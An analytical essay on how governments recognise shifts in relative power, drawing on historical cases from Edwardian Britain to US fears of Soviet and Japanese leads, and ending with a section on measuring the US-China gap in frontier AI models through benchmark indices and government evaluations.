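Americans are divided about their own position. The Star's *More than 50% of Americans believe China is winning* (2026) reports on a study of US opinion data from November. When Napolitan News (2026) asked voters in May about particular kinds of power, 62 per cent said the United States had the stronger military and 8 per cent chose China. On the economy, Republicans favoured the United States by 57 per cent to 16, while Democrats split 30 to 28. Both groups live in the same economy, so their answers probably reflect what they think of the president.

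### Harder tests for American power

William Wohlforth thinks observers exaggerate American decline because they hold the United States to a higher standard than other states. In *How (Not) to Evaluate U.S. Decline and the Emerging Great Power Rivalry*, an interview given during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, Wohlforth (2021) pointed out that no other country had tried to build a democracy in a divided, landlocked society 12,000 kilometres away. He compared the United States to a weightlifter who can lift 400 kilograms but fails at 1,000. That failure is little help in comparing him with rivals who have never tried more than 300.

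He adds that the United States uses much of its power to prevent things. If it deters an attack on Japan, nobody counts that as a success because nothing happens, whereas its wars against insurgents are visible and often go badly. He accepts that the United States was less dominant in 2021 than ten years earlier, but argues that people overstate the decline.

This is a sound objection to treating Afghanistan as a measure of the balance with China. It is less useful for judging the trend, because the United States attempted equally hard tasks, such as the war in Vietnam, when it was more dominant. A failed war can also reduce a country's actual power. In its 2026 index of power in Asia, the Lowy Institute, an Australian research group, gave the United States 78.9 and China 73.6, the smallest gap since the index began in 2018. *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (Shen, 2026) reports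 that Lowy attributed the change more to American mistakes than to Chinese progress. War in the Middle East had run down American weapons stocks and drawn forces away from Asia. *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (Ng, 2026) reports that the military gap is also the narrowest on record, although the United States still leads.

Wohlforth's argument also applies to China. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so estimates of its military power rest almost entirely on counts of ships and missiles and on military spending. Russia's army also looked formidable by similar measures until it fought Japan.

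## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the five historical cases. American fears take up two rows because they concerned two rivals. A question mark means an entry is doubtful, because scholars disagree or the evidence is thin.

| Case | Main indicators | Shift as later dated | Recognition | Direction of error | What prompted revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
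| Britain, 1895–1905 | Exports, income tax, battleships | Industrial lead lost between 1880 and 1900 | At sea about 1901; no change of policy on industry by 1906 | Too confident about industry, too gloomy about revenue | Boer War or new ministers (?) |
| Germany facing Russia | Army's readiness, later population and railways | Collapse in 1905, recovery by about 1912 (?) | Collapse at once, recovery 1912–14 | Russia's present strength too low; its future strength unknown (?) | Defeat by Japan, then the Great Programme |
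| Soviet decline | Missiles, later economic growth | Between 1970 and the mid-1970s (?) | By 1980 | Too confident around 1970 | A run of bad years |
| American fear of a Soviet lead | Land-based missiles, dollar cost of forces | No overall lead; arms purchases flat from about 1975 | 1983 | Rival too strong | Corrected CIA estimates |
| American fear of a Japanese lead | Trade deficit, chip sales, output in dollars | No overall lead; relative output peaked about 1991 | Mid-1990s (?) | Rival too strong | Japan's slump (?) |
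| China and the United States since 2008 | Output, comprehensive national power | Chinese gains throughout, except at market exchange rates after 2021 | 2009 and 2017 in Chinese official language; private views unknown (?) | Unknown (?) | Financial crisis, then Brexit and Trump's election |

Several of the later dates depend on which scholar assigned them. Doran and a co-author used capability figures to put Russia's low point in 1894, but *The Perception of Power* notes that by most accounts Russia was rising steadily then. According to Texas National Security Review's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson studies a Soviet decline that ran from 1983 to 1991. By those dates, the Politburo was worrying about decline three years before it began, rather than five to twenty years after.

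### How long a careful observer should wait

A leader who is slow to accept that the balance has changed may simply be waiting for enough evidence. How long he should wait depends on the size of the shift and on how much the figures jump about. Suppose a rival's economy really grows 1 percentage point a year faster, but the difference in any single year varies around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points, because of harvests, booms and slumps. The average gap over several years then has a standard error of 3 divided by the square root of the number of years. Researchers often treat a difference as established once it exceeds two standard errors, which takes

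years needed = (2 × 3 ÷ true gap)²

The average exceeds two standard errors only after 36 years if the gap is 1 point, but after 4 years if it is 3 points. The table applies the formula to gaps from the historical cases, still assuming a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Comparison | Gap, points a year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Britain, output per person, 1871–1913 | 0.67 | 80 |
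| United States and Soviet Union, output, 1975–85 | 1 | 36 |
| China and United States, output at purchasing-power parity, 2015–25 | 2.1 | 8 |

These waiting times give the observed gap only an even chance of passing the test. An observer who has that chance after 36 years would need about 73 years for a four-in-five chance.

No government could wait 36 years, and none needs to meet a scientist's threshold of two standard errors. A minister only has to decide which of two possibilities is more likely. If the true gap in growth rates were 1 point, and he assumed that the economy that had grown faster over the past ten years had the higher underlying rate, he would be right about 85 per cent of the time. He can also use other kinds of evidence, and four independent indicators, each as informative as the growth figures, would cut the 36 years to 9. Soviet leaders in 1980 knew about shortages,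 falling life expectancy and a lag in electronics as well as slow growth, so it was not rash of them to worry within a decade.

The same reasoning supports McKeown's objection that case studies cannot show that leaders updated too slowly. A perfectly rational observer starts with some belief about how likely a shift is and uses Bayes's rule to revise it as evidence arrives. Suppose he is trying to tell whether there is a gap of 1 point or no gap at all. If the gap is real, a typical year's figures raise the odds in its favour by about 6 per cent. He will reach even odds after about 12 years if he initially gives the gap one chance in three, but will need about 40 years if he gives it one in ten. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and cabinet papers rarely record what odds a minister gave. A historian who finds a lag of twenty years therefore cannot tell whether it was too long.

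In a note to *The foreign policy of a declining power*, McKeown accepts that a well-designed experiment can detect when people depart from Bayes's rule. Historians, unlike experimenters, cannot control the evidence.

His objection is weaker where people misread figures they already had. The Treasury could not have learned how much tax the country could bear from another ten years of Consol prices. A longer series would not have helped Americans who counted Soviet missile silos but left out submarines, or those who took a rise in the yen for a rise in Japanese output. The objection is also weaker when the gap is large. At 3 points a year, even the observer who starts at one in ten should reach even odds in four or five years, so a lag of twenty years would be hard to defend.

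### What experiments show about updating

The experimental evidence on how people update their beliefs is mixed. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) quotes a 2019 review by the economist Daniel Benjamin, which concluded that "people generally underinfer rather than overinfer". This would make them slow to recognize a shift in power. But the paper's own model describes a rational person who reads only the first part of the evidence because studying the rest takes too much effort. Compared with someone who has read everything, he may seem too slow or too quick to change his mind, although he drew the right conclusion from what he read. An MP who studied the number of battleships but not where they were stationed would be in this position.

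*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds that people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. The paper attributes this to people's imprecise sense of how informative a signal is.

A slow power shift mostly produces weak signals, since one year's trade returns reveal little about a trend. If officials overreact to weak signals as these bettors and investors do, they will make too much of each new figure. That pattern fits American alarm over missile counts and chip sales better than it fits a long delay in recognizing a shift. But unlike a bettor, who has to put a price on each piece of news, a cabinet can leave a weak signal off its agenda.

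### Shocks, generations and new people

Robert Jervis argued that sudden events change images more than slow developments do, because people can dismiss or absorb awkward facts that arrive one at a time but find this much harder when many arrive together. He would therefore expect weak signals to have too little effect. Friedberg also cites John Stoessinger, who thought most leaders will not examine their prejudices until they are "shaken and shattered into doing so".

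Deutsch and Merritt stressed generational change and also found that cumulative events shift collective beliefs more than spectacular events do, though over perhaps two decades or more. Snyder and Diesing attributed most change to new people taking office.

If Jervis is right, the same people should revise their views soon after a shock, whereas Snyder and Diesing would expect views to change after new people are appointed.

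The historical cases give the least support to the idea that governments change their beliefs by changing their personnel. Andropov urged intervention in Hungary in 1956 but ruled it out in Poland in 1981. Gromyko, who agreed with him in 1981, had been foreign minister since 1957. Moltke, who was chief of the General Staff throughout, called the conditions for war ideal in 1909 but despaired of competing with Russian numbers in 1914. Hu Jintao had led China for about seven years when he announced a change in the balance of forces, and Xi Jinping had led it for five when he called the trend irreversible. Britain is the only case where new ministers arrived at about the time official views changed, but the Boer War had begun only a year earlier.

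New people seem to matter more for what a government does about a decline it has already recognised. Andropov worried about Soviet weakness but would not leave Afghanistan. Gorbachev eventually withdrew, though he had also seen several more years of stagnation.

Shocks have a better record of changing perceptions. German opinion of Russia collapsed after Russia's defeat in 1905, and Chinese official language changed after the financial crisis of 2008. But a shock may change minds because it provides new information, in which case no special psychology is needed to explain the change. Fighting shows how good an army is, which a count of its soldiers does not, so even a perfectly rational German would have thought less of the Russian army after 1905. Tessman and colleagues cite the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, who argues that if wars result from disagreement about relative strength,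 they end when the opponents have learned enough about each other.

The Boer War is a better test of Jervis's idea, because it showed much about the British army and almost nothing about how much tax the country could bear. The Treasury's pessimism after the war was therefore an overreaction, unlike Germany's new opinion of Russia. A shock can prompt a reassessment without making the new estimate more accurate. *Decline or Renewal?* (Zelikow 2019) lists the "Boer War funk" and the alarm after Sputnik among crises that do not match changes in the economic data.

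Crises are also so frequent that some will precede a change of view by chance. If they occur at random, once every five years on average, about 45 per cent of three-year periods will include at least one. Finding a crisis shortly before a change of view is therefore weak evidence that it caused the change.

The Soviet case fits slow accumulation best. Soviet leaders faced a war in Afghanistan and a revolt in Poland around 1980, but in the transcripts they dwell on economic problems that had been growing for years. Deutsch and Merritt were apparently right that cumulative events can change beliefs, although this change took less than twenty years and did not require a new generation.

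### Divided departments and fixed indicators

Friedberg blamed Britain's uneven response on divided assessment. He expects other modern states to show the same pattern, with military concerns perhaps arising before economic ones.

The other cases support the idea of separate debates but not a fixed order. Soviet leaders became alarmed about their economy while they were still confident in their missiles. In 1982 Reagan thought the Soviet Union was ahead in weapons but in crisis at home.

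A central assessment does not seem to solve the problem. The Politburo could discuss every kind of power together, yet around 1970 it took equality in missiles as proof of a general advance. China has tried for decades to combine all kinds of power in one index, and its scholars still disagree about the country's rank. Someone has to choose the weights in any such index, and that choice hides the disagreements between departments without resolving them.

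Reliance on fixed indicators explains the errors better than rational caution or psychology does, especially their direction. Export figures understated American industry, dollar estimates overstated the Soviet military effort, and a strong yen inflated the dollar value of Japanese output. Anyone who knew how statisticians had compiled each figure could have predicted which way it would mislead.

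A fixed rule can also cause delay. McKeown's essay mentions the "ten-year rule", which the British Treasury imposed on the armed services after the First World War, requiring them to plan as if no large war would occur within ten years. The historian John Ferris found that at first nobody thought the ten years restarted each year. The rule began to affect budgets significantly only when the cabinet let the Treasury interpret it that way. The assumed war then stayed ten years off, whatever happened abroad, until the cabinet cancelled the rule in 1932.

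But a rule's survival does not prove that anyone believed in it. McKeown also cites the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argue that organisations adopt many rules because they look legitimate, and that people's behaviour often has little to do with those rules. The two-power standard may have been such a rule.

### Late recognition and false alarms

Recognition lag describes only some of these errors. The British Treasury saw a financial limit that did not exist, and Americans twice overestimated a rival.

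Some of these overestimates also came from recognizing a change late. The CIA was slow to notice that Soviet arms purchases had stopped rising, so the Soviet Union looked stronger than it was. Americans who expected Japan to keep gaining made a similar mistake. People tend to assume that a trend they have accepted will continue, so they may miss a rival's rise at the start and exaggerate it at the end.

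The idea that leaders extend old trends explains errors in both directions better than a rule that they always underestimate rising rivals. But it does not fit the British case, because the Treasury was not extending an old trend when it decided that Britain had run out of money. Unless the idea can also predict when people will accept a trend, it can explain any error after the fact.

Historians can also dismiss an alarm too early. Nau, in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, writes that Paul Kennedy's forecasts, apart from the one about Russia, did not fare well. He attributes this to Kennedy's model of international politics, which ignored national identities, including domestic institutions and policies. Kennedy had predicted that Japan and China would rise. Nau was right about Japan, but by 2025 China's output was a third larger than America's at purchasing-power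 parity. Fear of decline may also lead to reforms that prevent it, as Huntington believed of American pessimism, and a historian would then count a correct warning as a false alarm.

### Power and the sense of threat

In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy (2025) offers a psychological reason for overestimation. He argues that a sense of power makes leaders see more threats, because people who feel powerful rely more on gut feelings and existing beliefs and pay less attention to other people. Most theories of international relations instead assume that a stronger state feels safer.

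In a July 2021 experiment, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that there was a 10 per cent chance the neighbour would eventually use nuclear weapons against them. Some read that their own country was much more powerful and that an attack on the nuclear sites had a 90 per cent chance of success. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10 per cent chance of success. Those told that their country was more powerful rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was larger among people who already believed that other countries were hostile to China.

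A second experiment, in May 2024, had 1,434 American participants and added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. People in the powerful group were more inclined than those in the weak group to think the neighbour aggressive, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident in their judgement and saw the situation as more urgent. Their support for an attack was 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale.

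Pomeroy found that, in a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. With each one-point rise in his index of perceived Russian power, the odds that a respondent would call the United States a threat roughly doubled. He also analysed 300 volumes of American diplomatic documents from 1945 to 1988, containing 142 million words, using a computer model that measured how closely terms were associated based on the words around them. Terms for American strength were more closely associated with terms for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong threats than terms for American weakness were.

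The consistency across countries and methods is impressive, but the effects on perceived threat are small and the experiments have a flaw. The powerful group read that an attack would probably work, which is a good reason to favour one. Respondents may have first decided to attack, then rated the neighbour as more dangerous to justify it. One of Pomeroy's measures of intuitive thinking was whether respondents agreed that risky military action now was better than possible losses later, but someone with a 90 per cent chance of success could agree after careful thought. The terms for strength in the documents include "able" and "capacity", which officials naturally use when they discuss how to meet a threat. Earlier experiments by other researchers had mixed results, and in one, people in stronger positions saw less military threat.

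Pomeroy's theory also has a mixed record in the historical cases. It fits American fears of the Soviet Union. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1970, Nixon called the United States the strongest nation in the world, while a Pentagon official described the danger from new Soviet missiles at length. But German leaders were not afraid of Russia in 1909, when they felt strongest against it. They became afraid when they expected to fall behind. Soviet leaders were similarly relaxed around 1970, when they thought they were gaining, and feared an American attack in the early 1980s, when they thought they were losing ground.

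Fear is also different from an estimate of power. Leaders can count a rival's missiles correctly and still exaggerate its intention to use them. Pomeroy told participants how strong each side was, so the experiments cannot show whether feeling powerful makes people misjudge the balance of power.

### Which cases historians choose

The best-known cases may be well known because leaders failed to recognise the shift in time. Suppose leaders recognise 80 of every 100 power shifts promptly and the other 20 late. If historians study half of the late cases, because these ended badly, but only a tenth of the prompt ones, they will write about 10 late cases and 8 prompt ones. Their readers will conclude that leaders are usually late, although leaders are late in only one case in five.

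Friedberg's case was a real decline that people debated openly, while the two American alarms were about a decline that never happened. None of the five cases is a decline that went entirely unnoticed, and such declines leave few records because nobody argues about them.

Zelikow would choose cases by looking for great debates about relative decline in each great power's history. He considers decline a social reality made up partly of beliefs, so a study of how people react to it should start from what they believed. He criticizes Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent for choosing cases by economic output alone. Their list leaves out German fears before 1914, American worries in the 1970s, and China during the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, when tens of millions starved but the government became more aggressive abroad.

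Zelikow's method is better for studying what people do when they think they are declining. It cannot measure a recognition lag, because it finds only declines that people believed were happening, whether real or imagined. To measure the lag, a researcher has to identify the shift from figures first and then look for the beliefs, which is closer to what MacDonald and Parent do.

### Decline across many cases

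*Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent 2011) compares eighteen cases of "acute relative decline" since 1870. A case qualifies when a great power falls in the ranking by economic output and the change lasts at least five years. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, International Security's summary of the research, reports that between eleven and fifteen of the eighteen retrenched, meaning they reduced their commitments or passed the burden to allies. States that fell faster retrenched more. Six of the fifteen later regained their rank, while none of the states that failed to retrench did.

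The study measures behaviour over short periods, so it bears on timing. Over five years, declining powers raised military spending by 2.2 per cent on average, compared with 8.4 per cent for other powers. Declining powers were also 26 per cent less likely to start a dispute with another state. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018), a review of MacDonald and Parent's later book, describes the typical response as prompt and proportionate. If that is right, long delays in recognising decline are unusual.

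However, a state's behaviour does not reliably show what its government believes. A state whose economy grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly than its rivals' will have about 5 per cent less to spend after five years. If every state spent a constant share of output on defence, this alone would explain most of the 6-point difference in military spending, even if nobody had noticed a decline. The figures for disputes are better evidence of what governments believed, because slow growth does not automatically make a government cautious.

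A fall in rank is also a late point from which to measure a government's response. If a rival begins with 80 per cent of a state's output and grows 1 percentage point a year faster, it will overtake in about 22 years. A government that responded in the year its state was overtaken would look prompt in this study, even though the state had been losing ground for all of that time.

The cases are also not independent. Defense One points out that Britain is the declining power in six of the sixteen cases on the book's revised list, and Germany the rising power in eight. Britain may have been unusually good at adjusting. Defense One adds that losing first place matters far more than falling from third to fifth, so evidence from middling powers may not apply to the strongest one. *Pre-Emptive Decline*, an article in the Journal of World-Systems Research, starts from the opposite premise to MacDonald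 and Parent's, that the greatest powers are unable to recognise and cope with their deterioration, and asks why.

MacDonald and Parent's *Twilight of the Titans* rejects the view that interest groups and bureaucracies usually paralyse a declining state, because decline gives leaders strong reasons to overcome them. Yet its chapter titles allow for some delay in Britain, which "temporizes" in 1872 and "wakes up" in 1908, roughly the years when American and then German total output passed Britain's in Maddison's estimates. The Admiralty gave up competing with the United States in about 1901, some thirty years after American output passed Britain's but several years before German output did.

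## The United States and China in AI: what is measured and what could be missed

British ministers in 1904 had no census of production, so they judged industry by its exports. Governments comparing the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) have far more data, some of it only days old. Yet in the summer of 2026, estimates of the American lead ranged from zero to about eight months.

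Most of these estimates compare frontier models, AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models but keep the models themselves private. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, mostly publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### The gap in months

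Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every frontier model was American and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. Epoch measured it with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

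The table uses the scores that Epoch AI had on file in September 2026.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Best American score then | Gap in points | Months since an American model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 127.6 | 3.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 142.7 | 9.6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | 1 |
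| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | 4.2 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 158.6 | 7.6 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4 |

DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 were both 3 points behind the best American model, but that put V2 fourteen months behind and R1 only one. V2's lag was longer because American progress had been slow before it appeared. OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 already outscored V2, and over the next year American laboratories improved on GPT-4 by less than 2 points. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came later. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before. So a gap in months can grow because the leader has slowed down, as well as shrink because the follower has sped up.

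The number of months also depends on the counting method, because new models are released at intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to count: from the American model just above the Chinese one, from the one just below it, or from a smooth line drawn through all the American models. For R1, these methods give one, four and two months respectively. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K3's 90 per cent range is 154.7 to 159.7, which puts it between three and seven months behind on the American trend line.

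Stanford University's annual AI Index gives the gap as a percentage instead. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports it as 2.7 per cent, and Business Today (2026) quotes the Index's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed". In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent and called that the lowest on record. Such percentages mean very little, because a rating scale has no natural zero. On the Epoch index, Kimi K3 was also about 3 per cent below the best American model, but GPT-4, by then more than three years old, was only 22 per cent below it, and nobody would call GPT-4 nearly four fifths as capable.

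In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek's published results suggested that the model matched American models about two months old, but CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI assigns each task a difficulty and each model an ability, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were about fourteen times V4's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

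The disagreement with DeepSeek comes mainly from the choice of tests. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96 per cent on one mathematics competition and at least 97 per cent on another, which is too close to full marks to show which model is better. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and never published, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Developers can train a model for a public test, deliberately or not, but can hardly do so for an unpublished one. A similar disagreement arose two months later over Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of two American models from April and May 2026, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of a model from December 2025.

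CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, since it belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, which reduces the risk that it picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly. Epoch's scores are reassuring because they independently put V4 Pro about eight months behind. But the best Chinese model on Epoch's list that month was Kimi K2.6, which was five months behind.

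Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) announced that the "commanding lead" was gone, and noted that policymakers had taken comfort in a cushion of six to twelve months. The newsletter Interconnects thought the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five, which is close to Epoch's figure. Individual tests pointed in opposite directions:

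- People comparing web pages built by AI preferred Kimi K3's. According to The Decoder, it scored 1,679 and the best American model 1,631, a difference that on the usual scale means winning about 57 per cent of comparisons.
- On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, it got about 39 per cent right. Some American models approached 90.
- In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it failed on all 41 tasks to take full control of a target program. The strongest American models managed this on 20 of the 41 on average.

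By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in one well-known ranking, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Axios had judged China by its newest model in the week that model was released, when a follower always looks closest to the leader.

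### Chips, money, people and use

Computing power is the main input to a frontier model, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of the computing power on their list was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The list covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and it misses machines that their owners keep hidden. Axios reports that Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips through smuggling, and they can rent computers abroad.

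The computing power used to train a model predicts its score less well than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its guess for Grok 4, an American model released four months earlier, is 5 × 10²⁶, more than a hundred times as many. The two models scored less than a point apart on the index. Epoch labels the Grok figure "speculative", but even a large error would leave a wide difference in computing power.

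Chinese developers may be more efficient because they have to be. They may also have copied stronger models through "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov that distillation was not the only explanation. The distinction matters for assessing power because a laboratory that depends on distillation can follow the leaders closely but would struggle to overtake them.

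Private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. These figures leave out state funds, which are important in China, and what large companies such as Alibaba or Google spend from their own profits. China leads on several other counts, with 69.7 per cent of the world's AI patent filings and nine times as many new industrial robots as the United States. Patents are easy to count but vary enormously in value, as did the ships in the battleship returns of 1904, which included coast-defence ships.

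The same Index reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent. This figure measures the flow of new arrivals. The number of researchers already in the country, who build this year's models, changes far more slowly. If the fall lasts, its effects on American laboratories will appear gradually, long after the fall was first reported.

Adoption is the least settled indicator. A summary of the Stanford Index by Fudan University puts adoption by organizations at 88 per cent, but a firm that has bought a few subscriptions may count the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Depending on the source, China is either well behind the United States in everyday use or possibly ahead. Microsoft estimated that about 28 per cent of working-age people in the United States and 16 per cent in China used AI in the second half of 2025. China's internet registry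 put the country's users at 515 million in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft starts from data on the use of its own products, which are less common in China, while the registry relies on surveys.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, its first full reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value, almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the combined loss for American technology stocks at $1 trillion. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik.

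Much of the news was public well before the crash. DeepSeek had shown a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. On 26 December it published V3, the base model for R1, with a detailed report that gave the cost of the final training run as $5.6 million. By Epoch's later scores, the best Chinese model was fourteen months behind in May 2024, and V3 was about three months behind. The index did not exist yet, but specialists read the individual test results. Investors reacted only when the DeepSeek app reached the top of the American download charts.

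The reaction combined two beliefs, which have not proved equally accurate. One was that China had nearly caught up. R1 scored 3 points below the best American model, and Business Today reports that R1 briefly matched the top American model on Stanford's measure in February 2025. This belief was fairly accurate at the time, but R1 turned out to be a high point. American laboratories released stronger models that spring, and by November the gap was back to about seven months.

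The other belief was that good AI had become so cheap that nobody would need many chips. It rested on a misreading of the $5.6 million figure, which excluded DeepSeek's staff, its earlier experiments and the cost of buying its computers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued within days that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months old, and that its lower cost was in line with how fast costs were already falling. He was a competitor who wanted tighter export controls, so his word alone is weak evidence. But spending on chips kept rising, Nvidia's shares regained their earlier price by the end of June, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

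Officials then went to the other extreme. That autumn, when CAISI published its first test of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement on the website of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, that American AI "dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He made the mistake of treating one firm's poor result as a measure of China's overall strength, as Americans had done with DeepSeek's best result in January. Epoch AI's scores at the end of the year put DeepSeek's August model at 139 and a model Alibaba had released in July at 145. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November, it noted the growing number of Chinese companies near the frontier.

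The episode also shows how much a trend depends on its starting point. The best Chinese score rose by 11.9 points a year from R1 to Kimi K3, slower than the American trend of 14 points, but by 15.6 points a year from V3 to Kimi K3, which is faster. V3 and R1 came out 25 days apart, so an analyst can report that China is catching up or falling behind by moving the start of the series by 25 days, a much smaller adjustment than Chamberlain's choice of 1872 or Nye's of 1938.

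### The cost of a late estimate

An old estimate goes wrong in proportion to how fast things change:

error ≈ speed of change × age of the estimate

Before 1914, German output grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than British output. A minister in London who relied on year-old figures therefore had the ratio between the two economies wrong by about 1 per cent, which could hardly have affected any decision. In AI, a year's delay amounts to 14 points on the Epoch index. In early November 2026, the two best laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had top scores of 174 and 169. A year-old figure would thus have been wrong by almost three times the gap between them, and a four-month-old figure by nearly the full gap.

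Within about a week of that comparison, OpenAI released a model that roughly tied with Anthropic's. Scores on the index also change. In an earlier Epoch article, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's model a score of 166, which later tests or recalculation presumably raised to 169.

The comparison with 1900 makes the British look better than it should, however, because it compares the change in a ratio with the change in one side's score. If an analyst uses year-old figures for both countries, most of the error cancels. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 4.2 points in November 2025 and by 5.2 in July 2026, although both countries had gained more than 11 points in between. The error doesn't cancel when someone has new figures for one side and old ones for the other. This mistake is easy to make because officials hear about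 their own country's laboratories every day and may remember a rival by its last famous model. Anyone who still judged China by Kimi K2 Thinking in July 2026 would have put the gap at 16 points when it was about 5.

The delay in measuring released models can be very short. CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 a week after each came out, and on GLM-5.2 after about three weeks, by which time the frontier had moved less than a point. By contrast, the CIA took seven or eight years to notice that Soviet arms purchases had stopped growing. Busy ministers may not read the new figures, however, and many will know only the Stanford Index, which appears once a year.

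Changes of trend take longer to recognise. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and Epoch AI set out the evidence that progress had accelerated in a report of April 2026. Extended to that month, the old trend line gives a top score of about 143 and the new one about 160. Nineteen months is short by historical standards, but a planner who relied on the old trend until the report appeared would have underestimated the top score by about 17 points, more than the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.6.

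### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public scores cover only the models that companies choose to release. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some employees doubt whether the strongest can be released safely. At the current pace, an unreleased model six months ahead of the public frontier would score about 7 points higher, which is more than the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American model in July.

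An online comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, shows how release timing affects estimates of the gap. Counting only released models, the commentator put the American lead in April 2026 at under two months. But Anthropic already had its Mythos model internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Including Mythos raised the estimate to about six months. These figures are one commentator's guesses, but the reasoning is sound. If one side releases its models promptly and the other holds them back, comparing only released models understates the second side's lead.

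Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they hold back too. They have a commercial reason to publish their models, because open-weight models win users who would otherwise pay for American ones. A laboratory that believed it had overtaken the Americans might well stop publishing. According to Fudan University's summary of the Stanford Index, the most capable models are already the least transparent, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

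American officials can download China's best published models and test them on their own computers, while Chinese officials can at most use the American ones as customers. Neither government can examine unreleased models unless a company shares them or a spy steals them. Beijing may therefore underestimate American AI or fear the worst. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that others could use Claude and GPT to find and exploit weaknesses in software, according to ABC News. Kimi K3 lagged badly in that field.

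### Turning a model into national power

Even perfectly accurate scores would not measure how much a state gains from a lead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the state that invents a major technology often gains less from it than the state that spreads it most widely. He calls this spread diffusion, the movement of a technology from its inventors into ordinary use across an economy or an army. He focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which take decades to raise productivity across many industries.

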